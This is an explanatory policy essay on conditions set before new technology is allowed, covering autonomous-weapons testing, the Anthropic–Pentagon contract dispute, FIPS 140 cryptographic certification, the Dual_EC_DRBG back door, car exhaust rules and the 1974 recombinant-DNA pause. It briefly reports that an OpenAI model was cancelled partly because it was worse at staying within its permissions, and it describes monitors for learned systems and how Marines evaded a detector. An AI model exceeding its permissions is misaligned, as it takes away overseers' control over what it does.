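The department's advisers have said for years that its testing methods are inadequate. In 2016 the Defense Science Board found that existing methods could not properly test software that learns and adapts. A year later JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, doubted that the usual ways of verifying software would work on neural networks at all.

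Autonomous weapons are hard to test partly because they can face so many different situations. Engineers can test an ordinary missile at its highest and lowest temperatures and reasonably assume that it will also work in between. They cannot assume this about a learned image-recognition system, because a small change in a picture can change the system's answer. If ten features of a scene matter, such as light, dust and camouflage, and each has ten settings, there are ten billion combinations. Simulating them all at one test per second would take more than 300 years. Splitting the work among many computers would reduce the time, but a simulator can only present scenes that its designers thought of.

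An enemy will look for situations that testing missed. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, describes an example in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent six days training a system to detect approaching people by having US Marines walk around in front of it. They then asked eight Marines to reach it unnoticed. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. All eight succeeded. The system might well have passed thousands of trials with Marines who walked normally. The 3/n rule assumes that trials resemble real use, but an enemy who has studied the weapon chooses the conditions of use after the trials are over.

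Frequent software updates also make autonomous weapons hard to test. In 2022 and 2023, the research agency DARPA and the US Air Force let AI fly a modified F-16 fighter, eventually in mock dogfights against a crewed aircraft. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, so each flight partly tested a new system. Testing this way was safe because pilots on board could take over. A small attack drone has no pilot on board, and its operator may lose radio contact and be unable to intervene.

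The directive requires new tests after changes to a weapon's software, using the "best-available" methods. The FDA began with a similar rule for residues in meat and found that the standard kept changing. For weapons this may be an advantage, since the rule automatically requires better methods as they become available, although the best available method can still be poor.

### Who pays for better tests

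The Defense Department has funded much of the research itself. From 2018, DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme paid universities and companies to develop ways of checking systems that contain learned parts. One approach was to add separate software to monitor the learned part. In a project with Boeing, a neural network used a camera to steer an aircraft along a runway, while the monitor checked whether the images resembled the network's training images. If they did not, the aircraft could slow down or stop.

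A weapon could have a similar monitor that prevented it from firing. The directive already requires an autonomous weapon to end an attack, or ask its operator, if it cannot stay within the limits its commander intended. But a monitor helps only if it detects the problem. An ambulance painted in an ordinary colour may look like a familiar military truck, so the monitor would not stop the weapon from firing.

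The US Army also paid for early work by the roboticist Ronald Arkin on whether a robot could follow the laws of war. Arkin argued that robots might eventually treat civilians better than soldiers do, because robots feel no fear or desire for revenge. DARPA later started a programme called ASIMOV to develop ways to measure how well autonomous weapons handle ethically difficult situations. These projects show that the department takes the problem seriously, but they have not yet produced an accepted test for a weapon that learns and is used where civilians live.

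The department has also reduced its capacity to judge test results. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that somebody other than a weapon's buyers would assess whether it worked. The directive makes this office responsible for overseeing standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and evaluating whether the weapons it oversees meet them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said that much of its work duplicated what others did and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. That saving would equal about 2% of the $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the department's 2026 budget request.

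### A faster rewrite

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department, in memorandum NSPM-11, to update the directive within 90 days, by early September. The January 2023 version was still the latest when the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* appeared in July. The department must now also review the directive every year, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

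A yearly review is sensible for a rule that relies on unfinished research, because officials could add new test methods as researchers develop them. But officials could also use the review to weaken a requirement that was delaying a weapon. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would protect American troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or sped up deployment. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told clients that the update could radically change the American approach.

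Congress could make the requirements harder to weaken. Senator Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act) would put design and safety requirements for these weapons into law, so the department could not rewrite them on its own.

The pressure to deploy is also growing. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command at the end of September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

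### Calls for a moratorium or a treaty

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, asked every country to declare a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots until countries agreed on an international framework for them. Heyns doubted that the machines could follow the laws of war, and he questioned whether they should have power over life and death even if they could.

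His moratorium would have covered testing as well as deployment. A drone on a firing range poses little danger of escape, the risk that led Cohen and colleagues to oppose even building some AI agents. The argument for stopping weapons tests is political, because a government that has paid to perfect a weapon will be reluctant to give it up. But a moratorium on testing would prevent researchers from finding out whether the machines could meet the legal standard.

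Arkin supported a different moratorium, one that would end when robots could follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. This condition is much closer to being testable. Testers would still need to know how often soldiers attack the wrong people in comparable situations, and armies rarely have reliable figures.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for permanent limits on autonomous weapons: a ban on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, a ban on those that target people, and restrictions on the rest. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

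Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 they agreed to spend up to three years considering the elements of a possible agreement, but not to negotiate one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. ThePrint reported that the resulting draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will, which follows the talks, reported that some participants complained that earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared. Those were among the easiest parts of the draft to test.

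The expert group's chair told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The ICRC had called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding agreement. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Geo News, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules at the review conference in November, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference ended on 21 November with a promise to develop rules within two years, and left open whether they would be binding. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. For now, each country can decide what evidence to require for an autonomous weapon.

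### Which objections a test could answer

People who oppose autonomous weapons do so for different reasons, and a better test would satisfy only some of them.

| Objection | What better testing could do |
|---|---|
| The weapon may mistake civilians for fighters | Measure how often this happens under stated conditions |
| Users cannot predict what it will strike | Show where its behaviour is predictable, so that commanders use it only there |
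| Nobody would be responsible for an unlawful killing | Help, by making it fair to blame a commander who ignored known limits |
| Reliable, cheap weapons would make wars easier to start | Nothing, and it might make this worse |
| A machine should never decide to kill a person | Nothing |

The objection that nobody would be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does is partly a legal one. NSPM-11 keeps commanders at every level personally accountable for following the law, according to a summary in the Small Wars Journal (2026). That answers the objection, but holding commanders accountable is unfair if they had no way of knowing what the weapon would do. Good tests would give them that knowledge.

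The last objection, that it is degrading for a machine to choose which person dies, would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Better tests could reduce the number of weapons covered by the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, but its proposed ban on targeting people would remain in force however accurate the weapons became. A government that adopted the ban on targeting people but said it was only waiting for better tests would mislead the researchers it asked to develop them.

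### What Anthropic refused

In 2026 Anthropic tried to set its own release condition for military use of its Claude models. It supplied them to the Defense Department under a contract that excluded two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January the department adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed the exclusions, according to the Arms Control Association.

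Anthropic objected to the use of AI in fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were unreliable. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei supported the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence, but that today's frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to control them. He added that such weapons needed proper oversight and guardrails, which did not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make the models more reliable, and Amodei said the department had not accepted.

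Evidence could in principle reverse this refusal, but not the ICRC's objection to targeting people. But Amodei did not specify a failure rate, a test or any other evidence that would be enough, and the company would presumably have judged the result itself. The department could reasonably worry that the company would never be satisfied.

Even the term "fully autonomous" was unclear. Amodei meant weapons that take people out of the loop entirely, whereas the directive also counts a weapon as autonomous if an operator can stop it but does not have to approve its attacks. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls the lack of an agreed definition a critical gap.

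Amodei's worry about reliability was reasonable. Seven months later, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within its permissions. That is a serious fault in a coding assistant and would be far worse in a weapon.

The department replied that it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, and that it would not let any company dictate its operational decisions. If the first statement was true, the department would have given up little by accepting Anthropic's exclusion. The real disagreement was over the second statement. An elected government has a much better claim than a supplier to decide how a country fights, but a supplier may know how its product fails and can normally decline to sell it for a particular purpose.

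On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage or spy on American systems. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered the case. Neither decision settled whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon.

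OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. The contract allowed all lawful uses, but stated that the department would not use OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also cited the testing requirements of Directive 3000.09, specifying the 2023 version by date. OpenAI said this version would continue to apply to its models even if the department changed its policy.

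The date became important in June, when Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. If OpenAI's reading is right, its contract keeps the older testing requirements for its models whatever the new directive contains. The promise about human control may be weaker, because the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI argued that running its models only on remote servers, and not inside weapons, was another safeguard.

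Other suppliers are now less able to set conditions. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy, according to the Small Wars Journal. Officials can grant waivers of up to a year.

### The buyer as judge

The Defense Department wants autonomous weapons, pays for much of the research on how to test them, and decides whether the weapons pass. One person can hold several of these roles. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, led the department's negotiations with Anthropic. Under the directive, the holder of that post also oversees new test methods and is one of the three officials who approve a weapon's development.

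This arrangement has some advantages. An army that buys an unreliable weapon may lose battles and kill its own soldiers, so it has a stronger reason to want honest tests than a company selling a chatbot does. The department also has the firing ranges and the secret information about enemy countermeasures needed for realistic tests, both of which an outside laboratory would find hard to duplicate.

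But the department's interests do not cover everyone at risk. Foreign civilians bear much of the danger when a weapon selects the wrong target, and they have no part in the review. A weapon that often mistakes civilian trucks for military ones may still win battles. The department also has little need to finish a difficult test method if it can instead use an exemption, a waiver or a generous reading of "sufficient confidence".

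Congress is the most plausible outside check. It requires the department to report every year on the autonomous weapons it approves and on any waivers, and to notify the defence committees when it changes the directive. The committees can learn from those reports that officials approved a weapon. They would need expert testers who are independent of the weapon's buyers to find out whether the tests justified the approval, and the office that Congress created to provide such testers has lost half its staff.

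## Cryptographic certification and the wait for validated products

In the 1980s the Defense Department also set conditions for commercial computers. It wanted to buy them to handle secret information, so in 1983 a security centre at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-making and code-breaking agency, published criteria for grading them. People called the document the Orange Book after its cover. Its grades rose from D, for systems that met no higher grade, to A1, which required mathematical proof.

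### What a class A1 computer had to prove

The Orange Book dealt mainly with computers shared by people with different clearances. A common policy, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula put into mathematical form in the 1970s, has two rules. A program may not read a file above its own security level, and it may not write to a file below that level. The second rule stops a rogue program from copying a secret file to a place where an uncleared user can read it. If the computer starts in a state that obeys both rules, and every operation leads from one such state to another, it will never break them.

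| What the developer had to show | Evidence that A1 required |
|---|---|
| The security policy makes sense | A mathematical model, with a proof that it is consistent |
| The design obeys the policy | Formal proof where tools existed, informal argument elsewhere |
| The code matches the design | Informal argument |
| Programs cannot leak secrets by hidden signals, such as keeping a disk busy | Formal analysis to find and examine such channels |

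The drafters required only proof that the tools of the time could supply. They left proof of the code itself to a possible future class, and considered most of that class's improvements "beyond current technology". The seL4 team completed a proof of this kind for a small kernel in 2009.

A computer could also be proven to follow the rules and still be insecure. In 1987 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary computer, System Z, that responds to any request for a file by moving every file and user to the lowest security level. Everyone can then read everything, yet the computer is never in a state that breaks either rule, because the rules did not specify when a file's level could change.

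### Years of work for very few buyers

Very few products reached A1. Honeywell's SCOMP was the first, in the mid-1980s. A Boeing network system followed in 1991. A network processor from Gemini Computers reached A1 in the mid-1990s, more than ten years after the company was founded.

The government did not charge for evaluations, but they took so long that a product could be out of date when it received its grade. This happened even at C2, a much lower grade that required no proof. Microsoft received a C2 rating for Windows NT 3.5 in July 1995, two months after releasing version 3.51. The rating covered only computers with no network connection.

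Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest US computer makers, spent most of the 1980s on an A1 system for its VAX computers. The software let one machine run several operating systems at different security levels, and it worked well enough that the engineers did much of their development on it. Digital cancelled the product in 1990, after sending it to trial customers. Steven Lipner, who managed the project, explained that the company expected too few sales. Export controls limited the foreign market, and customers were moving from shared machines to networked workstations. Adding features to catch up was slow because each significant change meant revising the specification and the evidence as well as the code.

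Government demand was also weaker than the Orange Book suggested. Under a 1987 policy, agencies had to bring shared computers up to C2 by 1992, but they had no similar general duty to buy A1 systems. Sellers therefore had to meet a strict condition that buyers could largely ignore, and a company that paid for the proof could not count on selling the system.

The prospect of A1 systems did more for research. The NSA and other US defence agencies were major funders of formal verification in these years, as the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). They supported proof tools at the University of Texas, the research institute SRI and the System Development Corporation. The NSA's centre also kept a short list of tools it endorsed for A1 work, so developers knew what it would accept but were tied to ageing software.

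Companies later used some of this research. In the mid-1990s the chip maker AMD used ACL2, a proof tool from the Texas researchers, to check how a new processor did division. Its rival Intel had just lost $475 million because of a division error in one of its own chips.

### How a cryptographic module gets a certificate

FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, requires much less than A1 but affects far more products. A module is the hardware or software that encrypts a product's data, such as the code library inside a web browser. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme with Canada's cyber security agency. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* tells US federal agencies to treat data encrypted by an unvalidated module as "unprotected plaintext", however good the module is.

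NIST's *Modules In Process* sets out the steps. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory. There were 23 worldwide in October 2025 (Lawlor, 2025). The laboratory tests the module and sends the results to the government with a signed recommendation, and NIST collects a fee. Officials first check the submission for gaps. It then waits until a reviewer is free to examine it in detail and send comments to the laboratory, which may have to do more tests. If the laboratory's answers are satisfactory, officials issue a certificate, which normally lasts five years.

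Lawmakers who want licensed private verifiers for AI could copy this arrangement. The government's review guards against laboratories being too lenient with the vendors that pay them. But it also means the government can issue certificates only as fast as a limited number of officials can read the submissions.

FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard, covers attacks that extract a key by measuring a module's timing, power use or radio emissions. When NIST began accepting modules under this version in 2020, its list of approved tests for resistance to these attacks was empty. Vendors could still get a certificate and only had to document any protection they claimed.

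### When the queue outgrew the reviewers

Vendors spend most of the validation process waiting. Lawlor estimated that a typical validation at the lowest of the standard's four security levels takes about a year, including only two to four months of testing. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon module shows that it waited 329 days for a reviewer, and the review and comments then took 48 days. An Intel module waited 250 days out of 341, according to sec-certs. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimated that certification could take 18 to 30 months and easily cost more than $200,000.

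The move from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3 added to the delay. When NIST began accepting modules under the new version in September 2020, it already acknowledged a "significant backlog". It stopped taking most new submissions under the old version in April 2022, according to *FIPS 140 Validation*, a document from HCAI, a California health agency. NIST also set 21 September 2026 as the date after which agencies could use modules with the old certificates only in existing systems. But Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reports that only 19 modules had completed validation under FIPS 140-3 by early 2024.

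NIST kept the cut-off but relaxed the review by offering an interim validation to modules that had joined the queue before January 2024. SafeLogic's *NIST Announces Availability of FIPS 140-3 Interim Validation Option* explains that NIST wanted enough modules validated under the new version before the old certificates lapsed. *First SP800-140Br1 compliant FIPS 140-3 certificates*, by the testing laboratory atsec, reports that interim validation came with "a reduction in assurance" and certificates that lasted two years instead of five. NIST also started a project to automate more of the process.

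The cut-off took effect on schedule (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*), and by then the queue seems to have improved. Of the 173 modules on NIST's *Modules In Process List* on 20 November 2026, only 13 were waiting for a review to begin. Four of those, all storage drives from SK hynix companies, had been waiting since 2025. The vendor SafeLogic submitted a module in May 2026 and hoped to have it certified by the end of the year (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). Six months later, the module had reached the comment stage.

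### New algorithms without certificates

The queue matters more when agencies need new cryptography quickly. Most secure internet connections have relied on RSA or elliptic curves, two kinds of public-key cryptography, to agree on a secret key and check digital signatures. A powerful enough quantum computer could break both. NIST therefore ran a ten-year process to choose post-quantum algorithms, which should resist such computers. It published the first standards in August 2024, according to CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026). They include ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

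The government then set deadlines for using them. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports the deadline for new purchases for national security systems, which handle military, intelligence and classified information. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a June order by the White House budget director, sets the deadlines for other federal systems.

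| Deadline | What must use post-quantum algorithms |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems |
| End of 2030 | Key agreement in other agencies' most important systems |
| 2031 | Digital signatures in those systems |
| 2035 | Other agencies' remaining systems |

Validated products have arrived slowly. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, searched 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December and found 23, or 2.7%, that covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Of the 23, 17 were for software and six were for dedicated security hardware. Only 14 covered ML-DSA, eight of them for software. NIST had issued six of those eight in November, less than two months before the first purchase deadline.

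OpenSSL, a free library that a large part of the internet depends on, added both algorithms in April 2025 and received a certificate covering them about 19 months later, in November 2026. Many users must then wait for a manufacturer to release a new version of its product, because some products have OpenSSL built in and don't use the computer's updated copy. Hurst points out that a customer may have a deadline and no product that satisfies it.

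### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, NSA (2026) advised owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up the change immediately. It said AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It also told buyers to "prioritize appropriately validated products", which leaves some room to buy others.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI gave more detail in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or immediately threaten the public. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

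Neither company named the weakened systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". After a briefing, Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Officials have not confirmed either account.

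Otto linked the NSA's advice to a different discovery, reported in Anthropic's papers on lattices, which are the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The joint statement says the two are unrelated. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, had already found that the new attack on the NIST standards would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best known attacks. It advised against delaying the move to post-quantum cryptography, because the systems now in use would be far easier for a quantum computer to break.

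### How a missing certificate can weaken protection

Suppose an agency sent a document in May 2025 that must stay secret until 2045. It could have encrypted the document with a validated elliptic-curve module or with the new version of OpenSSL, which included ML-KEM but had no certificate. NIST's rule treated the second as no encryption at all, so the agency would have used elliptic curves. The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later. If an adversary copied the document and can break elliptic curves before 2045, the certificate that OpenSSL received in November 2026 came too late to protect it.

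The rule has a sound purpose, since a strong algorithm in faulty code may protect nothing. In late 2023 researchers found that some published code for Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM, leaked information about the secret key through the time a division took. But FIPS 140-3 had no approved test for timing attacks in 2020, so a certificate would not necessarily have ruled out this flaw.

Using both algorithms is a better default than forbidding the new one. In a hybrid connection, the two computers agree on one secret with elliptic curves and another with ML-KEM, then combine them into a single key. If engineers build it correctly, an attacker must break both methods. Since 2020, NIST's guidance has allowed the second secret to come from an unapproved method if the first comes from an approved one. An agency could therefore add ML-KEM before the implementation is certified and still keep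 the validated part. Vought's order warns that hybrids are complicated and calls them a stopgap, but an agency needs a stopgap during a 19-month wait.

The same problem could return if researchers improve the attack on lattices. CIRG recommends that NIST standardise more systems based on different mathematics, and that engineers make algorithms easy to replace. An agency bound by FIPS 140 would still have to wait for validated versions of the replacement. In October 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's final plan for the current change, more than two years after the first standards appeared.

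### A certificate for a suspected back door

Validation shows that a module implements an approved algorithm correctly, but the algorithm itself may be unsafe. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Cryptographic keys are safe only if an attacker cannot predict the random numbers used to make them.

The generator used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. "Multiplying" a point by a number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is extremely hard. At each step, the generator published most of the x-coordinate of sQ as its random output and used the x-coordinate of sP as its next secret number. Suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number d for which P = dQ. From one output, that person could try the 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits, recover sQ and calculate

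d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

This gives the generator's next secret number and therefore all its later output. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out publicly in 2007. They did not claim that anybody knew d, and nobody could practically calculate it from the points alone. But the points came from the NSA, and there was no public evidence that it had chosen them at random.

The standard described how users could generate their own points, which would have removed the danger, but it required any product seeking FIPS 140-2 validation to use the listed ones. A company that replaced them to protect its customers therefore could not have had that version of the generator certified.

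Suspicion grew in September 2013, when newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden described NSA efforts to influence encryption standards. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later removed it from the standard. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in a software product. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. In 2015, the network-equipment maker Juniper found that intruders had altered its firewall software. Outside researchers worked out that somebody had replaced the point Q, probably with one whose d they knew, which would have let them read customers' private traffic.

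In December 2013 OpenSSL announced a different fault in its version of Dual_EC_DRBG, a bug that prevented the generator from working at all in normal use. The code had repeatedly passed the official tests, but apparently nobody had tried to use it. Steve Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's validations, concluded that this kind of testing was not very useful for finding real-world problems.

### OpenSSL's first certificate

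OpenSSL's first validation had taken about five years. The Open Source Software Institute, a US nonprofit, ran the project with support from sponsors including a Defense Department medical-logistics programme. Agencies were buying validated modules from commercial vendors, and a free one could save them a lot of money. NIST issued a certificate in January 2006, withdrew it that July and issued a new one in February 2007.

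John Weathersby, who led the institute, blamed rivals for much of the delay. He told the trade press that they had sent the validation programme a stream of complaints, which his team called a campaign of "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). Companies that sold validated modules had a motive, but the public evidence for a campaign comes mostly from the people who ran the project, and it does not show that the complaints lacked merit.

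The officials also had a technical reason to hesitate. Most validated modules were finished products, but OpenSSL submitted source code for users to compile themselves, so reviewers had to decide how users could be sure they were running the version the laboratory had tested. When NIST withdrew the first certificate, the stated concern was how the module interacted with software outside it. Complaints about OpenSSL could have been right even if they served competitors' interests, as could the objections to generic versions of Premarin.

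The long review did not catch every serious fault. In November 2007, nine months after the second certificate, the OpenSSL project disclosed that the validated module could produce random numbers that were too predictable. A certificate covers only the version that the laboratory tested. Until NIST validated a corrected version, users who needed validated cryptography had to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a repaired one that the government would treat as providing no protection.

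## Exhaust controls, gene splicing and nuclear waste

Laboratories that certify cryptography test products that already exist, but three American rules of the 1960s and 1970s made permission depend on technology that nobody had yet built: a device to clean car exhaust, a bacterium too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and a permanent way to dispose of nuclear waste.

| Condition | Who could meet it | Who wanted it met | Time taken |
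|---|---|---|---|
| Two working exhaust devices (California, 1960) | Carmakers or independent suppliers | The suppliers and the state | Four years |
| A certified weakened bacterium (US, 1974 to 1976) | Biologists | The same biologists | About two and a half years from the first call for a pause |
| An approved means of waste disposal (California, 1976) | The federal government | Electricity companies, at first | Still unmet after 50 years |

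### A law that waited for two devices

By the 1950s scientists had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars. In 1959 California told its health department to set air-quality standards for vehicle emissions, and in 1960 it created the Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board to test and certify emission-control devices, according to the California Air Resources Board (2026). The department's standard allowed exhaust to contain 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and 1.5% carbon monoxide. In a 1960 resolution, the new board said its first tests would determine whether a device met that standard. California therefore had a test method, a standard and a board to apply them before it had any devices to test.

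The 1960 law made exhaust controls compulsory on new cars about a year after the board certified two devices, rather than on a fixed date. Requiring two prevented a single supplier from gaining a monopoly. But carmakers had no duty to fit the controls until two devices were certified, and four companies built nearly all American cars. If only those four had been able to apply for certification, they could have postponed the duty indefinitely by failing to produce devices that qualified.

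But the law let anyone apply. Records of the Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board show that two pairs of outside companies, Arvin Industries with Universal Oil Products and W. R. Grace with Norris Thermador, filed applications in the first half of 1961. Early in 1964 the carmakers said they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June the board certified four devices from independent suppliers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. Within about two months the carmakers said they could meet the earlier date with their own systems. The board approved Chrysler's system before the end of the year.

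The suppliers had met the condition but gained little from it, because the carmakers used cheaper engine adjustments and air pumps instead of buying the certified devices. The carmakers had some reason to doubt those devices, since several used catalysts, which the lead in petrol would soon have ruined.

Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*, a history of these rules, describes California's early programme as less successful than its designers had hoped. The state responded by tightening the standards and covering more pollutants. It added pollutants partly because engines adjusted to burn fuel more completely often produced more nitrogen oxides, which also cause smog and which the first exhaust standard omitted.

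### The smog conspiracy case

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reports that the government had encouraged the companies to cooperate on pollution control and now accused them of cooperating to impede it since as early as 1953. According to the court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* (1969), the department alleged that they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution-control equipment, and in buying patents for it from outsiders.

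Part of the dispute concerned a 1955 agreement under which the companies shared their patents on these devices. Sharing could have brought a good invention to every new car, but it also meant that a company that spent $50 million on a better device would have gained no lead over its rivals. Under California's 1960 law, an early success would also have required the company to fit the device sooner to every car it sold in the state. Each company therefore had little reason to spend much on research, even if nobody had agreed to stall.

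The two sides settled after eight months of negotiation, and the court entered its judgment on 29 October 1969, as a later U.S. Department of Justice filing confirms. The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine. The settlement barred them from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

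Because there was no trial, no court decided whether the companies had deliberately delayed anything. Later suits for damages did not settle the question either. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. The best public evidence is probably the carmakers' reversal in 1964, which shows that they could move faster than they had said, but not that they had agreed to mislead the state.

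### A deadline and its escape clause

In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, Congress set deadlines for cutting car emissions without waiting for the technology to meet them. Carmakers had to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% by the 1975 models, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by the 1976 models. A company could be fined up to $10,000 for each car that broke the rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone a deadline by one year only if the company had tried in good faith, the technology was not available and the delay served the public interest. The agency also had to consider a study by the National Academy of Sciences.

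Several manufacturers asked for the extra year in 1972. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused, although the academy had concluded that the technology would not be ready in time. Most of the test cars had not met the limits, but his staff had adjusted the results to predict that production cars would. In February 1973 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, sent the decision back to him in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The judges wanted better evidence that the EPA's predictions were reliable. Environmental Law Reporter's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) notes that they did not order a postponement themselves.

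The judges reached this view by comparing two possible mistakes. If the EPA granted an unnecessary postponement, one year's new cars would make the air somewhat dirtier. If it wrongly refused one, companies might have to stop production, which would badly hurt workers and the economy. The judges suspected that the government would give in before that happened. A company that had spent heavily to meet the limits would then be worse off than a rival that had done little.

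The argument can be put in numbers, although the court did not do so. Let p be the probability that the technology will be ready, and suppose that a wrong refusal does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary postponement. Refusing does less expected harm only if

(1 − p) × 10 < p × 1,

which means that p must be greater than 10/11, or about 91%. The same calculation would make a regulator of dangerous AI stricter. If releasing an unsafe model does ten times as much harm as holding back a safe one, the regulator should allow release only when it is at least 91% confident that the model is safe.

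The court accepted that customers might have fewer models to choose from, as long as companies could meet the general demand for cars. It said the "driving preferences of hot rodders" would not outweigh clean air.

Ruckelshaus granted the extra year in April 1973, and further postponements followed.

| Decision | Models that had to achieve the 90% cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide |
|---|---|
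| Congress, 1970 | 1975 |
| EPA, 1973 | 1976 |
| Congress, 1974 | 1977 |
| EPA, 1975 | 1978 |
| Congress, 1977 | 1980 for hydrocarbons, 1981 for carbon monoxide |

Congress also replaced the 90% cut in nitrogen oxides with one of about 75%. But the 1973 postponement came with interim limits strict enough that most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. Drivers therefore got much of the benefit years before the industry met the full standard. The EU set no interim requirements when it postponed its requirements for high-risk AI in 2026.

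### A pause that biologists asked for

In 1973 biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They usually worked with *E. coli*, whose relatives live in the human gut, and some feared that an altered strain could escape and spread a toxin or the genes of a cancer virus. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: adding genes for toxins or new antibiotic resistance to bacteria, and copying DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer.

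The pause was to last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to prevent the new DNA from spreading. The scientists who wanted to resume could do all the work needed to meet this condition themselves, whereas the later condition on heritable genome editing required public consensus. The letter had no legal force, but researchers seem to have obeyed it.

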